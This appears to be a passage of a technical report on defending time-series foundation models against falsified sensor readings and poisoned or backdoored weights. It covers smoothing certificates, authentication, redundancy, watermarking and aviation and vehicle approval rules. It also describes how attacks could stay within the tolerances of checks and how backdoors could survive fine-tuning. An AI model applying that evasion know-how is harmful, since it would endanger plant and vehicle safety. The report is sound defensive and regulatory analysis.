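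For a change twice as large, the limits are roughly the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles. Only about five of the forecasts from 1,000 noisy copies fall beyond each limit, so a reliable estimate requires many more copies. The range also depends on how much noise moves the model's forecasts. If it moves them by several bar, the guarantee still holds but is of little use.

This kind of guarantee limits the distance from the model's own forecast, not from what actually happens. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) presents this as a practical advantage because the forecast is available when the plant needs the guarantee. *TrajRS* (2026), which smooths predictions of where pedestrians will walk, checks whether a prediction stays within a safe distance of the person's actual path. That is closer to what a carmaker wants to know, but the actual path is known only afterwards, so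 the guarantee applies to recorded test cases, not live predictions.

### A smoothed anomaly detector

Liu and colleagues tested their method on three anomaly detectors, none of them a foundation model. The detector scored 1,000 noisy copies of each window of 50 time steps.

One defence was designed to give a guarantee based on dynamic time warping, which compares two series after letting each reading match one slightly earlier or later. If a signal arrives two seconds late with its shape unchanged, its ordinary distance from the original can be large, but the warped distance stays small.

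The table gives F1 scores for one detector, COUTA, before and during an attack that used the same warped distance.

| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary smoothing | Attack, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover telemetry | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Computer servers | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water quality | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
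| One series from a public anomaly archive | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The new method had the highest F1 scores under attack on all four datasets. These scores count a whole abnormal stretch as detected if the detector flags any part of it, so they are higher than ordinary F1 scores would be.

The attack budget was 1.0, while this detector's average guaranteed radius on the same datasets was between 0.06 and 0.18. Most of the attacks were therefore outside the mathematical guarantee, so it does not explain these scores, which are ordinary test results.

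The new guarantee also covers no attacks that the ordinary one misses, because in the proof every altered series within the warped radius also lies within the ordinary radius. The better test results may instead come from taking the median score and removing some of the noise before scoring.

The warped guarantee is also zero for signals that vary quickly. For an ordinary radius of 0.64 and 50 readings from one sensor, it is positive only if readings typically stay within about 0.09 of their neighbours up to four steps away. The pressure sensor's random scatter would be far too large for that. Liu and colleagues likewise found weaker robustness on datasets with many channels and high variance.

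Without an attack, noise sometimes improved detection and sometimes worsened it. At σ = 0.5, it raised COUTA's F1 from 0.794 to 0.961 on one set of spacecraft data but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.706 on the Mars rover data. On the server data, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raised the average guaranteed radius from 0.12 to 0.46 but cut F1 from 0.673 to 0.315.

Repeated runs also require more computing. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 runs in sequence take 10 seconds, which is too long for a sensor that reports every second. Running copies in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that require less computing, but their guarantee holds on average across inputs rather than for each one.

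### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a detector's label will stay the same if the input changes by less than a given radius, even if that label is wrong. A detector that labels a failing pump as normal can therefore have a large certified radius. A detector that never raises a false alarm in response to small alterations will also miss real symptoms of the same size.

The attacks most likely to matter in a plant are usually too large for the guarantee to cover. A constant offset of 2 bar on the pressure sensor shifts each reading by four standard deviations. Over 128 readings, this shift has an L2 norm of about 45, which is 70 times the guarantee's radius of 0.64. A replayed recording or a frozen value can be just as far from the true readings.

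The guarantee also applies to one window at a time. A forecaster that makes 86,400 forecasts a day needs a separate certificate for each. A slow drift can stay within the radius in every window but add up over many. If the drifting readings have already entered the window, the certificate only protects a forecast based on false data against further changes to that data.

### Protecting the readings

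Engineers can make false readings harder to insert and easier to detect, whichever model the plant uses. Little evidence shows how these measures work with foundation models, but their strengths and limits follow largely from how they operate.

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a reading and whether anyone altered it on the way. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the reading, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. An attacker without the key has about a one in four billion chance of guessing a four-byte code. The code must cover a timestamp or counter as well as the reading; otherwise an attacker could replay an old reading with its valid code.

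Message authentication would stop an attacker who controls only the network, as in most of the water-plant experiments. It would not stop one who has taken over the sensor or the controller, because that device holds the key. It also does not help when ice blocks the tube to a pressure transmitter, which then sends properly authenticated false readings. Old equipment may also lack the computing power to authenticate messages or the space in them for a code. In a car, a four-byte code would fill half of a CAN frame's eight data bytes.

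Redundant sensors reduce the effect of one false reading. If three transmitters report 80.1, 79.9 and 84.0 bar, a controller that uses the median acts on 80.1. An attacker has to falsify two of them to control the result. But three identical transmitters on one network may share a software flaw or a password, so engineers prefer sensors that work on different principles and send their data by different routes. Redundancy adds equipment and maintenance costs.

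Anand and colleagues give the classical condition for recovering a plant's true state from partly falsified sensors. If an attacker controls any M of N sensors and the operator doesn't know which, then any N − 2M sensors must be enough to determine the state. If one of three sensors is false, for example, each sensor must be enough by itself. In simulation, the researchers replaced corrupted measurements with TimesFM's forecasts and got a reliable estimate even when this condition failed. A forecast can replace a sensor only for a while, though, because it is based on readings from before the attack.

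Physical checks compare readings with laws such as conservation of mass, but every check has a tolerance that an attacker can exploit. The tank, for example, has a floor area of 2 m², an inflow of 3 m³ an hour and an outflow of 1 m³ an hour. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, their errors can add up to 0.04 m³ an hour, so the check must accept a mismatch of that size. Over a day, an attacker who stays within the tolerance could hide a change of nearly half a metre in the water level.

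Watermarking a control signal means adding small, secret, random variations to the commands sent to the equipment. Genuine readings contain the plant's response to the current variations, which a recording from yesterday lacks. Suppose the variations move the pressure up or down by 0.1 bar and other fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. If those fluctuations are independent, the response equals three standard errors after 225 readings, just under four minutes at one reading a second.

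Stronger variations would reveal a replay sooner but disturb the process more and wear out valves and pumps. An attacker who can read the commands and knows the plant well enough could also calculate the expected response. Anand and colleagues compare their hidden TimesFM detector to a watermark because both depend on keeping something secret from the attacker.

### Limiting what a forecast can do

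Operating limits let a plant reject forecasts of values that its equipment could not plausibly produce. A plant that accepts only forecasts between 75 and 85 bar would reject one that is wrong by 13.6 bar, the error implied by TimesFM's average score under gradient attack. It would usually accept one that is wrong by 1.3 bar, the error implied by the average black-box attack.

Limiting the controller's response to forecasts gives stronger protection. If forecasts can change the pressure target by at most 0.5 bar in total, even an attacker who controls the model completely cannot directly move the target further than that. This guarantee is easier to check than a smoothing certificate and covers every kind of attack on the model, including a backdoor. However, the limit also reduces how much accurate forecasts can help.

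Fallback control switches to a simpler controller when the readings or forecasts look suspicious. The simpler controller should not use the suspect sensor, or the attacker will control it too. Engineers also have to assume that someone will trigger the fallback deliberately. If running in that mode cuts a refinery's output by a tenth, an attacker can cause that loss just by raising false alarms.

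### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Liu and colleagues note that adaptive attackers can often bypass defences that lack a mathematical guarantee. Testing a defence with older attacks shows only that it stops attackers who don't know about it. At SWaT, fixed rules restored most of a detector's lost accuracy, but only until the attacker adapted to them.

A fair test therefore has to attack the whole system. An attack on an edited model should use the edited weights, and an attack on an ensemble should try to mislead all the models at once. An attack on smoothing should target the average over many noisy copies, because an attack calculated for one copy may fail by chance.

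Testers can also check whether the attack itself is working. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one, but in tests on Time-MoE it did less. If the attacker can replace every reading with any value, no forecaster should remain accurate. A defence that still seems to work under those conditions is probably only hindering the attack's search for damaging inputs.

*INTARG* describes an attack that targets moments when the forecaster's confidence is high and a false reading would do the most harm. This attack was also harder to detect than the one used for comparison. A test that spreads its changes evenly over time could miss a forecaster's weakness to attacks timed this way. For a live sensor, the test should also require the attacker to give each reading the same false value in every window that contains it.

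A robustness score alone is not enough to judge a defence. A program that always forecasts 80 bar has a perfect score because no attack can change its output. Researchers therefore also need to report the error on clean data, the error under attack, the rate of false alarms, and how quickly the defended model responds when the process really changes.

### Defences compared

The table includes two defences against threats covered earlier, the TimesFM detector and the methods for cleaning poisoned training data.

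| Threat | Defence | Evidence | Cost or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small calculated changes to readings | Adversarial fine-tuning | Substantial gains on foundation models (Zhang and colleagues) | Slow training; may reduce clean accuracy; cannot stop a uniform shift from moving the forecast |
| Known gradient attacks | Model editing | Squared error cut 96 to 860 times on four electricity channels (Achar) | Needs the clean forecast to calculate the edit |
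| Isolated spikes | Median filter | Follows from the calculation; no adaptive test found | Delays or weakens the use of the newest readings |
| Attack on one model | Ensemble of different models | Attacks transfer poorly between foundation models | Several times the computing; a uniform shift can mislead all of them |
| Any change within a small radius | Randomised smoothing | Mathematical guarantee; better F1 under attack for small detectors (Liu and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 runs per input; too much noise hurts detection |
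| Readings altered on the network | Authentication | Established cryptography | Key management and newer equipment; no help if the sensor is compromised |
| One false or faulty sensor | Redundant, dissimilar sensors and physical checks | Comparing sensors resisted crude forgeries in simulated water-plant tests | Extra equipment; small mismatches pass |
| Replayed readings | Watermarked control signals | Follows from how the plant responds | Disturbs the process; fails if the attacker can calculate the response |
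| Replay and attacks on the state estimate | TimesFM as a second detector | Detected both in simulation (Anand and colleagues) | Small adaptive test; missed most of each long anomaly in real plant data |
| Wrong forecast reaching a controller | Operating limits and fallback control | Follows from the limits themselves | Less benefit from good forecasts; attackers can trigger the fallback |
| Poisoned training data | TimeGuard (Nguyen and colleagues) and SafeTime | Both weakened backdoors on traffic data | Can raise clean error; cannot clean a downloaded model |

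## What would aviation authorities require?

Aviation authorities base their requirements mainly on how much harm a wrong output could do. An airline could probably use a time-series foundation model today as an extra source of maintenance advice, because engineers would still carry out every scheduled inspection. But neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has an established way to approve the same model for an onboard function that people's lives depend on.

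For example, a model could forecast an engine's exhaust temperatures either on the ground or in flight. On the ground, it would process the recordings from each flight and recommend an inspection when the residuals grow. In flight, it would make the forecast live, and its output would either warn the crew or go straight to the engine's automatic controller.

### How severity sets the standard

Early in a design, the manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and rates the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The table shows the usual severity classes for large aeroplanes. The software levels come from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The last column gives the hours of failure-free testing needed to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

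| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation required | D | – |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion |

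The class depends on how the output is used. A missed temperature warning may be minor if the crew has a separate gauge. A false warning is worse because it could lead them to shut down a healthy engine. If the same model fed the controllers of both engines, one false trend could cut thrust on both, which could be catastrophic. The rules for large aeroplanes also forbid any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

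### Why testing cannot establish the last figure

If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs enough hours for that chance to fall to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the required failure-free operating time T is about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, would take about 820 years to accumulate that. A single failure during that time raises the total to 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the model restarts the count.

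Testing against the limit for major failures is feasible, since the same fleet would fly the required 300,000 hours in a month. That is still a lot of data by research standards. If each time step in the *Pneuma* airline recordings lasts one second, all 71,451 flights total about 256,000 hours.

Engineers normally reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of each channel's failures also affect the other, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA therefore tells manufacturers who duplicate a function to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. Two foundation models could easily fail that check if they share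 training data or both rescale their input window.

Unlike a pump or a bearing, software doesn't wear out, and a programming error has the same effect every time the triggering input occurs. Authorities therefore ask for evidence of careful development instead of a failure rate for software, and they ask for more evidence when a failure would have more severe consequences.

Manufacturers organise that evidence under two standards, ARP4754B and DO-178C. Under ARP4754B, the manufacturer breaks each aircraft function into requirements for systems and their parts, and gives each part a level from A to E. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying the standard but no new obligations. Under DO-178C, the software team must then meet 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A. The team has to trace the code to requirements and measure how much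 of it the tests run. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A neural network can easily pass a code coverage test. Chronos-2 performs nearly the same multiplications whatever the input, so one forecast runs most of its code. Its forecasts depend on 120 million weights, and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes what a new standard would have to provide to address this problem.

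### Security has its own assessment

The calculation above assumes that failures are random, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. An attacker who finds an input that misleads a model can reuse it and choose the worst moment to do so. Even a model that has run for a billion hours without failing could therefore fail on the first day someone attacks it.

Manufacturers assess security separately from safety, using the process described in DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe). They identify how someone could reach the system electronically, work out which attacks could cause each failure, and judge how difficult each attack would be with the planned protections in place. Attacks with worse effects must be more difficult to carry out. The judgement of difficulty is qualitative, but the severity classes are the same as in the safety assessment.

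In one obvious scenario for the airborne model, taken from Mode and Hoque's study, a device connected to the aircraft's internal network injects false engine data. If the model's weights were public, the manufacturer could not count secrecy as a protection. Smoothing guarantees would add little, since they cover only very small changes to the readings. The manufacturer would have to base its case for approval mainly on protected networks, dissimilar sensors and limits on what the forecast can change.

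The ground-based model is not part of the aircraft, so DO-326A mostly does not apply to it. EASA's Part-IS rules cover much of what DO-326A leaves out. Since February 2026, they have required airlines and maintenance organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety, including risks from suppliers, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. An airline using this model would have to consider the database of flight recordings, the server and the downloaded weights. Part-IS contains nothing specific to machine learning, but EASA lists it among the regulations that its AI rulemaking may amend.

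### Maintenance advice and maintenance credit

The approval the ground-based model needs depends on whether people rely on its output without fully checking it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

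Suppose an airline inspects an engine every 500 hours and keeps that schedule after adding the model's advice. A false alarm leads to an extra inspection. If an attacker makes the model miss a worn part, the scheduled inspection can still find it, so the aircraft should be no less safe than before. This protection weakens if engineers begin to trust the model and hurry through inspections of engines it rates as healthy. EASA warns that people may over-trust such systems.

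If the airline wants to use the model's monitoring to justify inspecting every 1,000 hours instead of every 500, it needs maintenance credit, which is approval for monitoring to replace or alter accepted maintenance. An attacker who hides a fault from the model may then remove the only check for the next 500 hours.

The FAA's most detailed guidance on credit is MG 15, a section of advisory circular AC 29-2C that covers helicopters. The applicant has to account for the whole chain from the sensor to the result the engineer acts on, and rate the severity of a wrong result. Validation can use faults found in service or tests with deliberately damaged parts. The new monitoring then runs under controlled conditions for a period before the operator relies on it. For other aircraft, the FAA's AC 43-218 describes how operators can get authorisation for health-management systems. Since 2018, MSG-3,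 the method airlines and manufacturers use to plan scheduled maintenance for airliners, has also allowed monitoring as an alternative to some scheduled tasks.

Validation needs many examples of faults. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 90% of faults of one type, a tester must run it on 29 such faults with no misses. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99%, the tester needs 299. Airlines repair parts early, so few will have that many recordings of one serious fault. About 60% of the alarms from the best fault classifier on the *Pneuma* data are correct. That may be good enough for advice, but for credit an authority would also want to know how many faults the classifier missed.

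None of this guidance was written for foundation models, but an airline could apply it to one. A sensible start would be to compare the model's advice with the results of normal inspections for a year or two, which would put nobody at risk.

### EASA's rules for AI

The airborne model also faces AI-specific requirements, most of which were still drafts in late 2026. EASA set out its programme in *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the current phase runs from 2024 to 2027 and includes rulemaking and work on trustworthy AI tools.

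The 2024 concept paper (Issue 2) is guidance, not law. Under its limits on severity, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. Manufacturers can sometimes give redundant parts a lower level than the function they support, but EASA does not allow this inside the part of a system that contains the model.

A foundation forecaster fits both of EASA's categories, supervised and unsupervised learning. Training compares each forecast with the correct next reading, which resembles supervised learning from labelled examples. But nobody labelled the data, which is how EASA describes unsupervised learning. If EASA treats the forecaster as supervised, a live temperature warning could be acceptable as long as its failure were classified as no worse than major. If EASA treats it as unsupervised, it could support only minor functions,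 so an applicant would want EASA to decide which category applies before spending any money.

EASA also classifies systems by who acts. At Level 1, the system informs or advises and the crew decides. At Level 2, it can act, but the crew oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human supervision. The temperature warning is Level 1. A forecast that feeds an engine controller is harder to classify, because the controller adjusts the engine far faster than a pilot could review the changes.

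Issue 2 requires the applicant to define an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the model must work. For the exhaust-temperature model, this might include the engine type, phase of flight, altitude, outside temperature and sampling rate. The system must detect inputs from outside the domain and have a safe way to continue. EASA names sensor failure as one cause of such inputs, and expects this monitoring to be fairly simple for sensor data and much harder for images. A temperature above its normal range is easy to detect, but a frozen or replayed reading can stay inside every limit, and a window of thousands of readings has far more possible patterns than a set of ranges can describe.

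EASA expects the applicant to document where the data came from, how it was processed, how well it represents the operating domain, and how it is protected from corruption during storage and transmission. The training, validation and test sets must be separate, although some overlap may be acceptable in less critical uses. Further objectives cover deliberate data poisoning.

To demonstrate robustness, the applicant has to show that the model works in all foreseeable conditions and estimate how much worse it will do on new data than on training data. If a model is wrong on 1.0% of training windows and the estimated gap is at most 0.5 percentage points, the safety assessment should allow for a 1.5% error rate. EASA points out that such figures are averages. A small average error is poor evidence of security because an attacker looks for the worst input.

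EASA accepts that engineers may never fully understand a neural network, and lets applicants offset part of that uncertainty through the design of the system around it. For example, a simple limiter, developed as conventional software, could stop the forecast from changing thrust by more than a small amount. The model's errors would then have less effect, and its required assurance level might fall. But EASA does not let these measures make up for an incomplete safety or information-security assessment.

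EASA's trustworthiness proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn much of this guidance into formal specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments were open from November 10, 2025 to March 10, 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. As of September 2026, EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

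In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12. It adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A controller that acts on forecasts without real crew oversight would probably fall under this draft, which is the least settled part of EASA's framework.

### The industry standard and the FAA

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many aviation standards, are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would supplement DO-178C and ARP4754B. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

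SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which presents the seventh draft to the FAA, limits the first edition to supervised models that do not learn in service, at level C or below. The draft treats the model and its data processing as one unit. This suits foundation models because one processing step, the rescaling of each window, causes much of their sensitivity to false readings. Information security is outside the draft's scope, and a separate EUROCAE report on it was also still a draft.

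The FAA has published less detail, and its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan that sets no technical requirements. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" models, whose weights are fixed before use, from "learning" models, which keep changing. One of its seven principles is to use existing aviation processes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Weitering's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) notes that the roadmap gives no dates, whereas EASA's expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss approval early. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, still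 describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

| Subject | EASA | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | FAA roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Define it, detect inputs outside it and respond safely | Set the model's requirements from those of the whole system | No technical requirement |
| Data | Document origin, processing, representativeness and protection | Set data-quality requirements at system level | No technical requirement |
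| Robustness | Show it for all foreseeable conditions | Meet set performance thresholds; attacks out of scope | No technical requirement |
| Learning in service | Monitor for drift and control each version | Not allowed | Treat fixed and continually learning models separately |

A zero-shot model satisfies a ban on learning in service because its weights stay fixed, but its forecasts still adapt to whatever enters the context window, including false readings. An authority could reasonably ask for limits on that adaptation and for control over any recalculation of the alarm limits.

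### What a publicly pretrained model could not show

EASA allows applicants to use open-source data. They may also treat a later stage of processing as the data's origin if they can explain how the data reached that stage. An airline could not explain this for most foundation models, because it would have only a published list of datasets. It would be better placed to do so for Chronos, because the model's training files are public.

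Foundation model development also follows the wrong order. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 journal article, explains that the operating domain should guide how developers select and prepare training data. The developers of a foundation model chose their data years before any airline defined an engine-monitoring task. Some of that data, such as Wikipedia page views, does not represent exhaust temperatures during a climb.

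An airline could treat the pretrained model as a starting point, fine-tune it on its own documented flights, test it on others and ask the authority to judge the result. This is a good way to assess accuracy. Flights recorded after the model's release cannot have been in its pretraining data, so they make an independent test set, and the test is valid however many weights the model has. But an airline that fine-tunes the model loses the convenience of zero-shot use.

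The reply is much weaker on poisoning. Good results on ordinary flights do not rule out a backdoor, and further training may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Without the training records, the airline has no practical way to show that the weights have not been poisoned. An authority might accept limits around the model instead at level D, but this would be harder to justify at level C. EASA's initial restrictions exclude levels A and B.

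An easier option for an airline with its own recordings is to train a simple linear model such as DLinear, which outscored the foundation models on *Pneuma*, and document every flight in the training data.

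## What would vehicle approval require?

No vehicle regulation sets a minimum level of robustness for a forecasting model. In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, a carmaker has to convince an approval authority that it has identified and handled the risks of false data. The carmaker could probably do this for a foundation model that gives early warning of battery faults, as long as the car's own battery protection works without the model. In the United States, a carmaker doesn't need an authority's approval before selling the car.

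### Approval before sale, or enforcement afterwards

In the European Union, the UK, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval, a formal finding that a vehicle design meets the rules. The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to this system. The UN regulations used in type approval were made under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

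American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets federal safety standards and can order recalls, but its cybersecurity advice is voluntary. If an adversarial attack on a battery monitor led to car fires, the agency could act, but no official would have examined the monitor's model beforehand.

China approves vehicles under its own standards. Its mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 1, 2026, and will apply to existing types from 2028. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's processes with specific technical requirements and vehicle tests.

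### What the UN regulations require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires approval in two stages. First, an authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, testing and monitoring threats throughout a vehicle's life. The certificate lasts up to three years. Second, the authority assesses each vehicle type. The manufacturer must supply a risk assessment that includes the vehicle's interactions with external systems, and the authority tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

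The regulation has covered all new cars in the EU since July 2024. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, Great Britain has applied it to new vehicle types since June 1, 2026.

The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval. A company that supplies a battery or a cloud service answers to the carmaker, usually through a contract. When a carmaker downloads a free model, the developer signs no such contract, so the carmaker has to manage the risk alone.

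*UN Regulation No. 156* covers software updates and again requires a management-system audit and a vehicle assessment. The manufacturer must record every software version, protect updates from tampering, and determine before each update whether it affects anything an authority has approved.

### What the ISO standards add

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main engineering standards for vehicle safety and security. They are voluntary, and Regulation 155 mentions three of them only in a footnote, as examples of what assessors should know. In practice, manufacturers use them as evidence. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers Regulation 155 a close match for ISO/SAE 21434.

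| Document | Source of harm | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Deliberate attack | Analyses threats, rates the risks and chooses how to treat them |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunction, such as a failed sensor or a programming error | Rates how severe, how frequent and how controllable each hazard is, which sets a safety level from A to D |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A system that works as designed but not well enough | Looks for conditions that make it behave dangerously, including ones nobody foresaw |
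| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI in the vehicle | Builds a safety argument from the data, the design and the tests |

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to issue than a full standard. ISO has also been preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, planned for publication in 2027.

### Which document covers which problem

Suppose a battery cell is at 45°C and the monitoring model rates it as healthy. If a broken sensor reported 25°C, ISO 26262 covers the problem. If someone falsified the reading, ISO/SAE 21434 covers it. If the reading was correct but the model was trained on data from cars in a cooler climate, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover it. Engineers who see only the readings may be unable to tell a broken sensor from a falsified reading, so separate teams could each assume another has covered the case.

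| Problem | Main documents | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Altered readings | Regulation 155, ISO/SAE 21434 | ISO/PAS 8800 also covers robustness; ISO 21448 excludes attacks |
| Poisoned data or weights | Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 (suppliers), ISO/PAS 8800 (data) | None gives a test that would reveal a backdoor |
| Distribution shift | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Both cover it for a model in the car |
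| Sensor fault | ISO 26262 | A model misled by the fault may also fall under ISO 21448 |
| New weights sent to the car | Regulation 156 | The other documents determine which tests to repeat |

The UN rules cover poisoning least thoroughly. UNECE lists dozens of example threats that every manufacturer must consider, and none mentions machine learning or training data. The closest entry is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which describes a backdoored model well. The listed protection against it is only to follow good cybersecurity practice in development.

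The ISO documents in the table also don't fully cover a cloud model. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 deal with systems in the vehicle, and ISO/SAE 21434 allows engineers to consider outside servers but does not include them in its scope. ISO/PAS 8800 covers a vehicle's interactions with outside AI but leaves the development of that AI to other guidance. Regulation 155 closes part of this gap, because its risk assessment has to include external systems and its list of threats begins with back-end servers. But it addresses attacks, so none of these documents clearly covers a cloud model that fails without an attack, for example in an unusually hot summer.

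### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for self-driving cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists an audited safety management system, credible test environments, monitoring in service and a data recorder among the requirements. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and set no single performance score. If an automated car used sensor forecasts to plan its braking, the safety case would have to cover the robustness of those forecasts.

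The rules were not yet in force in early December. The draft Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice dated July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News gave a period of about one month, which cannot be right for this regulation. An interpretation document should tell assessors what evidence to expect. It was on the forum's agenda for November, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a vote planned for March.

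The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement but supported a parallel set of rules that each country must write into its own law. China is already drafting mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, as Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports.

### A worked case: the battery monitor

Suppose an electric car sends its cell voltages and temperatures to the manufacturer's servers. A foundation model there forecasts the readings, and if the residuals suggest that a cell is deteriorating, the manufacturer asks the owner to visit a workshop. The car's battery-management system works separately and disconnects the battery when a reading passes a fixed limit.

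Under ISO/SAE 21434, the analysis begins by rating the harm that falsified readings could do to road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four areas (safety, finances, operation and privacy). An attacker who hid a failing cell could remove the early warning of an internal short circuit. Disconnecting the battery cannot stop such a short, which can start a fire, so the safety impact is severe. An attacker who caused a false warning would leave the owner without the car for a day, which is a moderate operational impact.

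The next step is to rate how feasible the attack is. One method in the standard assigns points for what the attacker needs, and more points mean a harder attack. The table gives illustrative judgements of the scores for two designs. The first accepts readings without checking who sent them, while the second has authenticated readings and tighter server access.

| What the attacker needs | First design | Second design |
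|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 21 |
| Feasibility | High (0 to 13) | Low (20 to 24) |

The standard's example matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk score from 1 to 5. Hiding a failing cell scores 5 in the first design and 3 in the second. The score for false warnings drops from 3 in the first design to 2 in the second.

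The manufacturer can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Avoiding it would mean dropping a service that catches real faults, and insurance would share the cost of a fire without preventing one. The sensible choice is to reduce the risk with the second design and retain what is left, provided that the car's own protection never depends on the cloud model and the manufacturer does not use the model to justify fewer inspections. A warning inside the car could lower the impact by giving people time to get out, but that argument is weak for a car charging in a garage overnight.

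Hardening the model would not change either total, because analysts can rate a threat by its easiest route, and replaying old readings takes less skill than calculating an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial fine-tuning may still be worth doing, but it would not by itself justify a lower risk score.

The ratings also understate the severity of an attack on the server because they measure harm to individual road users. Falsifying data from 100,000 cars can therefore score the same as falsifying data from one. A manufacturer would be wise to consider fleet size separately.

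UNECE suggests comparing different sources of information to counter manipulated data, but these comparisons would miss some false battery readings. If 96 cells in series each read 3.70 volts, the whole battery should read 355.2 volts. A battery-voltage sensor accurate to 0.5% allows a mismatch of about 1.8 volts, so this check would miss a false change of 0.1 volts in one cell. Comparing the server's copy with the car's own log would detect readings altered after they left the car, but not readings falsified at the sensor.

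### What an assessor could ask to see

Regulation 155 requires enough testing to show that the protections work, but it does not specify how much is enough for a neural network. The approval authority focuses its own tests on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The Italian Type Approval Authority's guidelines (2022) provide one report template for the management-system audit and another for the vehicle tests, so evidence about a neural network could appear in both.

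In the most useful test, the manufacturer could replace the model's output with "healthy" for every cell, then create battery faults on a test bench and show that the car still protects itself. This would cover altered inputs, distribution shift and backdoors without attacking the model, because it assumes that the model has failed completely. It would not show how well the model's early warnings work.

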